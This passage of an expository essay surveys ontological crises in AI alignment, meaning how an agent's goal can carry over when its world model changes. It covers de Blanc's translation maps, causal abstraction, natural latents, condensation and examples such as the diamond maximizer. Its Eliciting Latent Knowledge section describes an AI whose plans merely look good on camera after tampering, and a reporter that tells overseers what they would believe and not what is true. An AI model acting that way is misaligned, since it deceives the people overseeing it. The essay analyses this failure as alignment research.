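So a change that looks like adding one cell is neither an exact expansion nor an exact refinement. The happy years raised a similar problem. "Two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" both described C in the old corridor, but in the new one they describe cells 3 and 4 respectively.

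This result depends on treating the cells as the possibilities. If the agent's list had entries like "the corridor has four cells and I am in C", the discovery would add five entries, which is an expansion. De Blanc similarly suggests replacing the two models with a single one that has utilities for only some of its states. The agent would then have to extend its utilities to the remaining states, so calling the change an expansion does not solve the problem.

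### Comparing decision processes

One early reader of de Blanc's paper thought it highly premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about choosing an ontology were open. Another saw no reason to use the Kullback-Leibler divergence in particular, and pointed out that it is not symmetric.

Research on reinforcement learning now offers a symmetrical alternative. A bisimulation metric, originally designed for states of a single decision process, counts two states as close if they offer similar rewards and lead to similar states. According to *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), earlier work extended the metric to pairs of processes without establishing that the result still behaves like a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*,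 prove that their version is symmetrical and satisfies a triangle inequality. They use it to put an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by transferring a policy from one process to another.

This does not solve de Blanc's problem, however, because the metric compares rewards as well as movements. It therefore requires rewards for both processes, and an agent in an ontological crisis has none for its new states.

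### Causal abstraction

Another body of work concerns models at different levels of detail, such as individual voters and voting blocs. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine their values, and an intervention sets a variable to some value regardless of its equation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, begin with a condition that Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed for when a coarse model H is a faithful simplification of a detailed model L. It uses a map τ from detailed states to coarse ones and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones:

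τ(P_L after intervention i) = P_H after intervention ω(i), for every allowed i

In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same probabilities as simplifying first and then intervening.

In their example, a campaign can show one or both of two advertisements to 99 voters, divided into three groups of 33. Members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model keeps only the number of supporters in each group and the winner, which reduces 2⁹⁹ voting patterns to 34³ = 39,304 combinations of totals. It is faithful as long as interventions change only the advertisements. Forcing the third voter to vote yes would have no obvious counterpart in the coarse model.

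Beckers and Halpern think this condition is too weak, because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of ω, can hide important differences between the models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example where the condition holds even though the coarse model has lost a causal link, and adds that one could rename the variables to describe something arbitrarily different. Beckers and Halpern propose a series of stricter conditions. In the strictest, constructive abstraction, each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, and the map between states determines the map between interventions.

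There is still no agreement on which condition suits which purpose, according to Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They derive several of the existing ones from a single equation. If Q is a question that one can put to both models, such as what follows from an intervention, then

τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

They also take first steps towards relating quantum circuits, as the detailed models, to classical causal models, in order to explain what quantum AI systems do. An agent that has replaced a classical model with a quantum one would also need this kind of relation to keep using its old goal.

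If an agent's new model is the detailed one and its old model the coarse one, an exact abstraction gives it a function τ from new states to old ones, as in a refinement. The agent can use τ to carry over its utilities, but this guarantee holds only if its old possibilities have survived. After a reconceptualization, it has to use an approximate map instead. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) evaluates such maps by the average discrepancy between the two routes.

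The corridor example shows that this average may determine very little. Suppose that φ maps cell 3 to B with probability λ and to C with probability 1 − λ, and maps the other cells as before. For each of the five cells and each direction, we can compare stepping then translating with translating then stepping, and measure how much probability ends up in the wrong place.

| Move | Probability in the wrong place |
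|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | λ |
| Left from cell 3 | λ |
| Right from cell 3 | 1 − λ |
| Left from cell 4 | 1 − λ |
| The other six moves | 0 |

The average over the ten moves is 0.2 whatever λ is. By this measure, it is equally good to treat the middle cell as B, as C or as any mixture of the two, whereas an even split is best by de Blanc's measure.

Allowing more complicated maps makes the fit less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Most researchers who use causal abstraction to interpret networks allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Without such a limit, the existence of a map is no more informative than the existence of the product of two lists.

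All these difficulties come from changing the variables. In *Unintended Consequences*, the agent changes its causal model but keeps the same variables. A governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people breed cobras for the money, and many escape. None of the causal models he had taken seriously can explain the growing number of snakes, so he adopts another. The theory gives him probabilities for this situation, even though he had assigned it probability zero. Utility is one of the variables, so every model he might adopt already determines how well off he is.

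### Concepts that any good model must contain

The methods so far start with two models and look for a map between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead try to identify concepts that will survive translation into a model nobody has seen yet. A latent is a variable that an agent posits to explain its observations, such as the temperature of a gas. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latents. The first agent wants a guarantee that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whatever that turns out to be. It has this guarantee exactly when its latent meets two conditions:

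- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once the latent is known.
- **Redundancy:** each of X₁ and X₂ is enough by itself to determine the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. An example in *Elementary condensation*, a 2026 essay on a related theory, fits this definition. A fair coin determines whether the topic is animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. With two such words, the topic is a natural latent, because we can infer it from either word, and once we know it, knowing one word doesn't help us predict the other.

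The guarantee holds because any latent that the second agent uses must explain everything the two words have in common. Both words contain the topic, so the latent must contain it too. Otherwise, the words would still be correlated once the latent was known.

The conditions are also necessary. The second agent can use the first word itself as its latent, because once that word is known, it has no uncertainty left that could be correlated with the second word. The second agent is therefore guaranteed to be able to recover the first agent's concept only if the first word determines it. By the same argument, the second word must determine it too. If we replace "dog" and "saw" with "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, the topic still explains why the words are related but is no longer a natural latent. An agent whose latent is the first word cannot recover the topic when that word is "crane".

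Temperature therefore seems to be more than a lucky choice of goal. Widely separated parts of a gas at equilibrium all have the same temperature, and their detailed states are roughly independent once the temperature is known. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts, and explains how they are related, must contain something that approximately determines the temperature. An agent whose utilities depend only on temperature could carry those utilities over to the new theory. The new theory need not determine the path of an individual particle, because measuring one part of the gas does not reveal the path of a particle in another.

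The guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Either batch is usually enough to determine the first batch's median, which records whether heads or tails was more common. Someone who has only the second batch has about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about that median. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

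Such approximations are easy to get wrong. Wentworth and Lorell had published a related result about replacing a latent with a random sample, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that it was mistaken. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, obtained the intended result by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The choice of divergence can affect whether a result holds, so the reader who questioned de Blanc's choice raised a substantive point.

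Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone and accounts for everything that connects the two. The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, and this is often false when one agent has changed its mind. The agent reaches the right end of the four-cell corridor three steps after leaving the left end, but needs four steps in the five-cell corridor. It gave up its old model because of such differences. The theorem still applies to any pair of observations on which the models agree, so it can protect some of the agent's concepts, but not those it needs for the predictions that went wrong.

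### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas people usually organise what they know into many concepts at different levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers whole systems of latents. *Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, illustrates it with an information desk. The clerks keep information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Anything relevant to several questions should go in a shared notebook, because otherwise the clerk would fetch several copies of it.

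Suppose there are now three words on the same topic, and the questions are what each word is. Any single word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Any two words together contain three bits, because they share the topic. *Elementary condensation* compares three ways of filing this:

| Filing system | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| A complete notebook for each word | 4 |
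| One notebook for the topic, tagged with all three words, and one for each choice | 3 |
| The same, but with the topic tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 4 |

In the third system, the notebook for word 1 must include the topic again. The second system is a perfect condensation, which means that for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain.

Eisenstat's central theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same questions. For any set of these questions, the contents of all the notebooks tagged with at least that set in one condensation determine the contents of the corresponding notebooks in the other, and vice versa. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, from March 2026, shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case.

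*Condensation* notes that a perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a lamp that is lit exactly when they match. Together, these three facts contain two bits, because any two determine the third, but no single fact provides any information about another. If each fact has its own notebook, the clerk fetches three bits instead of two to answer all three questions. If both coins are in a shared notebook, the clerk fetches two bits instead of one to answer a question about the lamp alone. The theory also ignores how much computation it takes to turn the notebooks into answers.

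A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, but the match between concepts can be looser. In his survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat describes the path of a random walk by dividing it into shorter and shorter intervals. If two people divide it at different points, none of their concepts correspond one to one, but he expects each concept in one system to be nearly determined by a few concepts in the other. That would be enough to carry over a utility, though the agent would have to compute it from several new concepts.

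There is little evidence yet on whether real AI systems condense their data well. *Elementary condensation* applies the score to features extracted from small language models. On artificial data with known concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, got 86 per cent of the way to the ideal score. An older statistical method, principal component analysis, did better when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. The essay does not test whether two systems with good scores have the same concepts, which is the claim that matters most for translation.

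### Ties, new sensors and the authority of the map

In the earlier example of the lamp and its switch, a translation based only on movements could swap "lit" with "dark". De Blanc's observation terms prevent this if the agent can see the lamp. But if the lamp is in a locked room, the swapped map and the correct map both fit perfectly. The procedure can't break the tie, because he requires it to ignore labels. Averaging the two maps' utilities wouldn't help, since "lit" and "dark" would then have the same utility and the agent would no longer have a goal.

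Near-ties are also a problem. The maps de Blanc reports for the corridor, which split cell 3 evenly between B and C, have a total mismatch of about 6.9. If φ instead maps cell 3 entirely to B, the best ψ gives a total of about 7.3, and mapping cell 3 entirely to C gives exactly the same total. The procedure selects the even split, but de Blanc does not explain why a difference of 0.4 should determine what an agent wants. The search can also stop at a local optimum, so two agents with the same models and the same old goal could end up with different new goals, depending on where their searches began.

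New sensors cause a different problem. If an engineer replaces the agent's camera with sonar, the columns of A₀ and A₁ list different readings, so they can't be meaningfully compared. Natural latents and condensation have the same problem, since natural latents require two agents to predict the same observations and condensation requires them to answer the same questions. De Blanc could drop the observation terms and rely on the actions. But if the motors are new too, and the agent doesn't know which of its new actions is "left", a translation that reverses the corridor fits as well as the correct one, and the goal of standing at the right end may become the goal of standing at the left end.

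The best remedy is probably to keep the old equipment running alongside the new for a while. An agent with both a camera and sonar could learn which readings go together, just as the physician could link the humours to modern diagnoses while he still thought in both sets of terms. De Blanc lists changed sensors and motors as an open problem, along with time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and efficient ways to find maps between large models.

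Even if there were a single best map and the sensors never changed, it would not follow that a rational agent must use it. Karni and Vierø derive reverse Bayesianism from an assumption about preferences between bets, so anyone who rejects the rule can say which assumption they reject. None of the methods in this section has a comparable argument for its map. An agent can maximise expected utility with any utilities for the five new cells. Its old utilities do not rank those cells until it has chosen a map, so they are no basis for calling that choice a bad one.

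There is also reason to doubt that the agent should always want the closest fit. Suppose the designers chose D because there is a charger at the right end of the corridor. Then cell 5 is the correct translation. But if they chose it because the door is at the left end and they wanted the agent exactly three steps away, the correct translation is cell 4, the answer de Blanc calls a stretch. The old utilities and the two models are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer in both.

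A defender could say that the map is a default that designers choose in advance, not a requirement of rationality, and that the agent follows it because they defined its goal that way. This seems the best way to understand de Blanc's proposal, and it means that a map should be judged by whether its results are what the designers wanted. They can easily check this for a corridor of five cells. It would be much harder for a model that the agent had learned for itself and that they did not understand, which is the case where de Blanc wanted an automatic translation.

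## Alignment's standard examples, sorted by kind

The standard examples in alignment involve different kinds of change, though writers often discuss them as if they raised the same problem. The best known is a machine that makes diamonds, whose goal must still apply after a change its designers did not foresee. Others are a believer's loss of faith, a robot that collects coins and an AI that guards a vault. Several of these examples involve ordinary refinements that existing models can represent.

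### Diamonds, nuclei and isotopes

*Ontology identification*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's website Arbital, discusses how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the AI's model, a carbon atom is a token with the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with, and the utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. The AI then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no 6s, so the utility function has nothing to count.

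The article calls the task of reattaching the goal "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc's translation maps look like one. But the possibilities themselves change only mildly. Carbon atoms are the ones with six protons in the nucleus, so a nuclear description of the world determines the atomic one. Each old arrangement of atoms is a union of finer nuclear arrangements, which makes the discovery a refinement. It is also an expansion if the old model treated atoms as permanent, because nuclear physics allows histories that model left out, such as one in which a carbon atom in a diamond becomes nitrogen.

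The AI therefore keeps its old possibilities and lacks only the function that maps the new ones to them. Most models of growing awareness include this function.

Learning about isotopes divides "carbon" again. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same chemical bonds. If the AI was 80 per cent confident that a rock contained diamond, under reverse Bayesianism it should remain so. The rule does not cover whether diamond made of carbon-14 is worth as much as the ordinary kind.

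Programmers could easily settle that question by accident. The article suggests that they might guess what carbon would look like in an unfamiliar model and write a search for it, such as a search for a thing made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs that shares Xs with four similar things. If these are electrons, protons and neutrons, the description fits only carbon-12. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. An atom inside a diamond fits the description only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, and the probability of that is 0.989⁵, or about 0.95. The AI would ignore about 5 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond and would have a reason to purify its carbon first.

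The article compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once we describe minds by their parts, we find that chimpanzees have some of the parts but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. How much chimpanzees matter then depends on how we define "person" in terms of these parts. This too is a refinement, and it is hard because the old values do not determine the new ones.

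When the AI adopts quantum theory, how much more changes depends on how it defines carbon. A count of nuclei with six protons has a good counterpart in quantum theory, but a count of classical atoms with exact positions and paths has only an approximate counterpart, so in that case the change is a reconceptualization.

According to the article, the AI would probably run into trouble long before it discovered new physics, because it would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. This change might only rename the possibilities. By the definitions used here, the AI's awareness would then be unchanged, but a program that looks for 6s would still fail.

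### The believer who loses faith

The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) doubts that losing faith is an ontological crisis, or at least a severe one, because a world with gods, oneself, other people and "dumb matter" is not very different from a world with only the last three, which is the special case where the number of gods is zero.

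That description fits a believer who had always regarded atheism as possible. She moves probability from one possibility on her list to another, as in ordinary learning. For a believer who had never considered a world without God, the change instead begins with an expansion, which adds godless worlds to the list. If she later concludes that a God of the kind she believed in was never possible, she also deletes all the possibilities she started with, so she has no ratios between their probabilities left to guide her.

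Her goals can change dramatically on either description. A commenter on Dai's post imagines a believer for whom God's displeasure matters more than everything else combined. While she believes, her other concerns only break ties. Once she no longer takes God into account, those concerns guide all her choices. A small loss of confidence would not have this effect, because as long as she gives God any positive probability, the slightest difference in the risk of displeasing him still outweighs the rest. Her behaviour changes abruptly, and only when that probability reaches zero or she removes God from her list.

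### Coins, pain and copies of oneself

Dai's own examples are harder. In the simplest, a robot collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects, with some school physics and rudimentary psychology, and its utility function takes those objects as inputs. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function receives particles instead of coins and returns an error, and the robot crashes.

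As a change in possibilities, this is again a refinement, or very nearly one. Two arrangements of the house that differ in where the coins are must also differ in where some particles are. Borderline cases, such as a half-melted coin, are rare enough that almost any sensible rule for them will do. The robot stops working because nobody gave it the function from particles to coins.

Dai thinks people are in a similar position with pain. In our everyday model, an amount of pain is something like a label attached to a person, and physics contains no such labels. If the arrangement of matter in a brain determines how much pain there is, physics refines our everyday model, and we lack the function just as the robot does. But borderline cases, such as the fetuses and animals Dai mentions, are common and important. If no fact about particles determines whether some of them are in pain, the old possibility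 "this creature is in pain" is not a union of physical possibilities, and the change is a reconceptualization.

Changes in how someone understands the self can also be classed as either expansion or reconceptualization. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.7 to being in Paris tomorrow and 0.3 to being in Rome, then learns that someone may copy her tonight and send one copy to each city. She had treated the two possibilities as mutually exclusive, so if she adds a world in which both happen, she has expanded her list. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio of 7 to 3 between the worlds in which she is not copied, but her selfish preferences do not determine whether to count one copy, both or their average in the new world. She has instead reconceptualized if she decides that "I am in Paris" was incomplete all along, as "simultaneous" was before relativity, and is true only relative to a copy.

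Dai says that people do not make these transitions in practice. They keep their everyday model and their values, and consult physics only when they need it for a particular prediction. He calls this clever but doubts that it would work in a world where minds can be copied and merged. He also raises the possibility that no sufficiently principled translation of our values exists, which would give some people good grounds for nihilism. One commenter replied that there are more likely to be too many translations than none. If we require only that the robot still collects coins in an ordinary house, a great many utility functions over particles will meet the requirement. This seems to describe most of the examples better, since the old goal is usually compatible with several new ones.

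### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built this excess of translations into a definition. In his *Technical model refinement formalism*, a model has a set of features, a set of environments it applies to, and probabilities. A new model refines an old one if a function q maps some or all of the new environments onto all the old ones, and the new probabilities are at least as good. Apart from the condition on probabilities, q is the function f that defined the growth of awareness, so Armstrong's "refinement" includes expansion. One of his examples is an expansion because it extends a model from a training environment to a wider test environment. Another is a refinement in the narrower sense because it adds rotation to a model of planets that do not collide.

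Armstrong then asks what happens to a reward function R. A reward function R⁺ for the new model agrees with the old one if

R⁺(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that q matches with an old one

The reward "splinters" if there is no single natural R⁺ that meets this condition. In one of his examples, an AI learns in an environment where happy people always smile and unhappy people never do. It gets a reward of 1 for happy, smiling people and 0 for unhappy, unsmiling ones. It then moves to an environment where happiness and smiling no longer always go together.

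| | Reward in training | If the reward was for happiness | If the reward was for smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happy, smiling** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unhappy, not smiling** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Happy, not smiling** | none | 1 | 0 |
| **Unhappy, smiling** | none | 0 | 1 |

Both candidates are simple and agree with everything the AI has seen. If the AI had never considered the two mixed cases, adding them is an expansion. If it had listed them but given them zero probability, its list is the same and only which cases occur has changed, which is how Karni and Vierø would model the doctors in Panama. The question about the reward is the same either way.

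*GIFT* (2026) describes the same failure in robots that learn rewards from demonstrations. If the demonstrations use a paintbrush, the learned reward may give arbitrary values to states that contain modelling clay, even if the clay plays the same part in the task. *GIFT* proposes basing the reward on the person's high-level intention instead of correlations in the training data, which amounts to adding information that the old reward function lacked.

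Armstrong's condition is too restrictive when a new distinction divides an old possibility, because the equation gives both parts the old reward. Carbon-14, for example, would have to count fully as carbon. On this definition, a reward can splinter only over environments that q leaves unmatched, so the definition excludes cases in which a refinement gives an agent a good reason to value the parts differently.

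Armstrong also uses the term for larger changes. His talk *“Generalised” models* lists Aristotelian, Newtonian, relativistic and quantum physics under "physical model splintering". The step to quantum theory only approximately meets his formal definition, because no function maps quantum states back to all the classical ones.

### The vault

The AI in the vault example does not have to change its mind. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that protects a diamond from thieves. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good only because the actions let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must in some sense have worked this out to predict the video, so the designers add a "reporter",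 a component they train to answer questions about what is really happening.

There are still two possibility spaces here, but they belong to the AI and its overseers instead of to one agent at two times. In the simplest version, the AI's space is a refinement of the overseers' space. A person might distinguish only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the AI's predictor might record what is at every point in space. A short program can search those points for the diamond and report which of the person's three possibilities holds.

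The difficulty is getting the reporter to learn this program. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does so a direct translator. They contrast it with a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. If the designers train the reporter only on cases where people can tell what happened, both kinds give the same answers on those cases. If people sometimes mislabel the cases, the simulator fits the training data better.

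Penalising complicated reporters does not reliably help, because the simulator could be simpler than the translator if the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time, since the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they find possible counterexamples to that as well.

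De Blanc's method of comparing models could also favour the wrong translation. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and uses a trick unknown to humans to make the camera still show it. The predictor gives this picture a probability of 1. If the human model gives it a probability of only 0.001 when the diamond is gone, the correct translation adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the mismatch, while the false translation, "the diamond is safe", adds almost nothing. If the human model allows for a faulty camera, the two translations may fit equally well. The correct translation fits better only if the agent can take an action that would expose the theft, such as sending a person into the vault.

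Christiano and colleagues also consider that the model that predicts best might "throw away all of those familiar nodes", such as "diamond" and "robber", instead of extending human concepts. An AI might make long-term forecasts from principles of sociology that never refer to individual people. Its list of possibilities would then be coarser than ours in that respect, and a possibility about one person's beliefs would be neither on the list nor a union of possibilities that are. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones. These would be replacements.

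The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes, for ARC's contest for solutions, that both models reflect some underlying reality and that a mapping between them exists. This assumption excludes the worst cases of replacement, where no mapping exists. The remaining problem of learning the mapping is hard even when the AI's model is an exact refinement of the human's, and models of growing awareness do not address it.

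### Ranking crises by the damage they do

Armstrong's 2011 typology of ontological crises classifies them by their effect on the agent's goal. Pärnpuu reproduces it:

| Effect of the crisis | Danger |
|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | None |
| Its goal is completely scrambled, and it cannot influence whether the goal is met | Low |
| Its goal is completely scrambled, but it can influence whether the goal is met | Very high |
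| Its goal contains a lot of noise | Maximal |
| Its goal contains some noise | High |

Armstrong ranks a noisy goal as more dangerous than a scrambled one, even though it is less damaged, because people would find it harder to notice that anything had gone wrong.

This ranking does not follow the kinds of change. The coin-collecting robot and the diamond maximizer that starts to ignore carbon-13 both undergo a refinement, but the robot stops working, while the maximizer carries on with a slightly altered goal. An agent that regulates temperature can give up classical atoms without damage to its goal if it adopts the quantum definition of temperature. Armstrong's example, the case behind the happy-years calculation, is an agent that maximizes pleasure over time and then discovers relativity. It undergoes an expansion and then a reconceptualization, but the damage to its goal depends on which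 clock it uses.

The typology helps designers decide how worried to be, but not how to find a remedy. To repair a slightly noisy goal, they need to know whether the agent lacks a value for a new possibility, a way to divide an old value, or a map between two models. Pärnpuu's own sorting is closer to this purpose. He argues that "ontology identification problem" is an umbrella term, and separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context, such as moving to a culture where pointing a finger is an insult. He treats goals about things that don't exist, such as a nonexistent sister, as a special case.

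### An agent that cannot change its list

An early respondent to the typology questioned whether a designed agent would ever have such a crisis. If its designers state its prior probabilities and utility function in the same ontology, it can never abandon that ontology. It will either become increasingly confused or find a way to explain its observations in the old terms. Its utility function applies throughout, although it may no longer correspond to the world as the designers intended.

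*Ontology identification* describes a diamond maximizer whose only hypotheses are universes made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot adopt quantum theory. The simplest explanation it can consider is that its camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that is simulating quantum physics.

Conditioning can quickly lead the agent to this view. Suppose the agent gives the giant computer a prior probability of one in a million and ordinary atomic worlds the rest. Suppose the experimental results have a probability of 10⁻¹² in an ordinary atomic world, where many instruments would have to fail in just the right way, and 1 if the computer exists. The odds in favour of the computer are then 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², or a million to one.

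The agent has followed the rules of Bayesian reasoning, its list has not changed, and its utility function is still well defined, so the objection is correct about the agent. But the agent now believes that the carbon around it is only data in a simulation, and that real diamonds exist only in the universe outside. It will try to increase the number of diamonds there, and according to the article, it is not obvious how it would behave as a result.

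The article compares this to an agent that does consider quantum universes but does not care what happens in them. If Q is the set of quantum universes and each has the same utility c, then

EU(act) = P(Q) × c + the sum of P(state) × U(outcome) over all other states

As long as the agent's acts don't change the probability of Q, the first term is the same for every act and cannot affect the agent's choices. The agent therefore behaves just like one that gives Q a probability of zero.

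AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, avoids this problem by considering every computable explanation of its sensor readings, so it never has to add one or posit a giant atomic computer. But each explanation is an arbitrary program, and nobody knows how to look inside such a program and count the diamonds, so the designers cannot define the goal. A narrow list of hypotheses lets them define it, but the agent may then misread the evidence. The article suggests looking for something in between, such as a language of causal models that could explain any observations and in which "diamond" would be a natural category. It notes that the best explanation in that language might again be a simulation of something else.

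A fixed list of possibilities spares the agent a crisis, but its designers still face one because their possibilities include real diamonds made of quantum matter and the agent's do not. This is the situation in the vault, except that here the AI has the poorer model. Asking the designers for help might not work either, since the agent also needs to recognise them. In the article's example, it looks for programmers made of carbon atoms and finds only quantum fields.

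### Experiments with learned world models

The objector thought it unlikely that anyone would build an agent with a hand-written prior and a matching utility function, and current agents do learn their models from data. A direct experiment would define an agent's goal in terms of the states of its learned model, let the model change, and measure what the agent then pursues. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 has been found.

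The nearest study is Nijjer's *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026). It uses DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and then trains its policy on sequences it generates with that model. The agent learned small grid puzzles one after another, and Nijjer tested which of its components had forgotten the earlier puzzles. Each experiment had three runs.

In one experiment, Nijjer froze the policy once the agent had mastered a task, then kept training the world model on another task without replaying the old experience. The policy's score on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 out of 1. The internal states that the frozen policy took as inputs had changed, much as the coin-collecting robot's had.

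In another experiment, the agent learned four tasks in a row while replaying all its past experience. It still forgot one of them, finishing with scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 on that task in three runs. Yet the part of the world model that predicts rewards still distinguished success from failure on the task 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as well as when the agent first learned it. Nijjer then froze the world model and trained the policy to imitate the quarter of its imagined sequences that the model rated highest. Scores rose to 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85 with no new experience, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the same imagined data failed in all three runs.

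In a sense, the agent's standard of success survived changes in its model even when its behaviour did not. But it survived because the reward predictor kept training on old episodes already labelled with the correct rewards. A diamond maximizer that has just discovered isotopes has no such labels for carbon-14. Nijjer also did not freeze the reward predictor while the model changed; freezing it would have been closer to de Blanc's problem. The experiments used simple puzzles and a world model with 17 million parameters, and Nijjer does not claim that the pattern holds in larger settings.

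Other recent work studies related questions. *AnyGoal* (2026) reverses the problem by giving existing world models new goals. The models often fail even when they have encountered the relevant states and actions before, in different combinations. *Before We Adapt* (2026) finds that the internal representations of one agent, TD-MPC, remain sensitive to changes in physical conditions that a reusable representation should ignore. Goals defined over such representations might be unstable even when the agent has discovered nothing new. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) has no fixed goal. It explores unfamiliar games and forms hypotheses about both the kinds of object and the goal, so it can revise them together. This approach suits games in which the agent has to discover the goal, but not machines whose designers already know what they want.

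### The examples and the models that fit them

| Example | Kind of change | A model that represents it | Does the model also say how to revise? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diamond maximizer learns of nuclei** | Refinement, plus expansion if atoms can change | Heifetz and colleagues' linked spaces | For beliefs, with Schipper's rules; not for goals | The function from nuclei to atoms |
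| **Diamond maximizer learns of isotopes** | Refinement | Dietrich's grouped outcomes | Only for outcomes that stay undivided | A value for carbon-14 |
| **Diamond maximizer with classical atoms adopts quantum theory** | Replacement | De Blanc's pair of models | It proposes a best-fitting map | A reason to accept the map |
| **Believer who had considered atheism** | None; ordinary learning | The standard Bayesian model | Yes, by conditioning | A new goal, if the old one was to please God |
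| **Believer who had not** | Expansion, perhaps then deletion | Karni and Vierø's for the expansion, Bradley's for the deletion | Only the ratios of old probabilities, while the old list survives | Probabilities and values for godless worlds |
| **Coin-collecting robot** | Refinement | Heifetz and colleagues' linked spaces | Not for goals | The function from particles to coins |
| **Pain** | Refinement, or reconceptualization if physics leaves some cases open | Heifetz and colleagues' for the first, de Blanc's for the second | Not for borderline cases | A decision about which creatures count |
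| **Copies of oneself** | Expansion, or reconceptualization if "I" was incomplete | Karni and Vierø's for the expansion | Only the ratios of old probabilities | A value for worlds with several copies |
| **Pleasure maximizer learns of relativity** | Expansion, then reconceptualization | Steele and Stefánsson's for the expansion | For some beliefs; not for the goal | A choice of clock |
| **Happiness and smiles come apart** | Expansion, or none if the mixed cases were listed | Armstrong's | For old cases; not for the mixed ones | Which feature the designers meant |
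| **Vault, where human concepts survive** | Refinement | Beckers and Halpern's causal abstraction | Yes, once someone has the map | A way to train the AI to use the map |
| **Vault, where they do not** | Merger or replacement | De Blanc's pair of models | It proposes a map, which may be the wrong one | A test of whether a map is correct |
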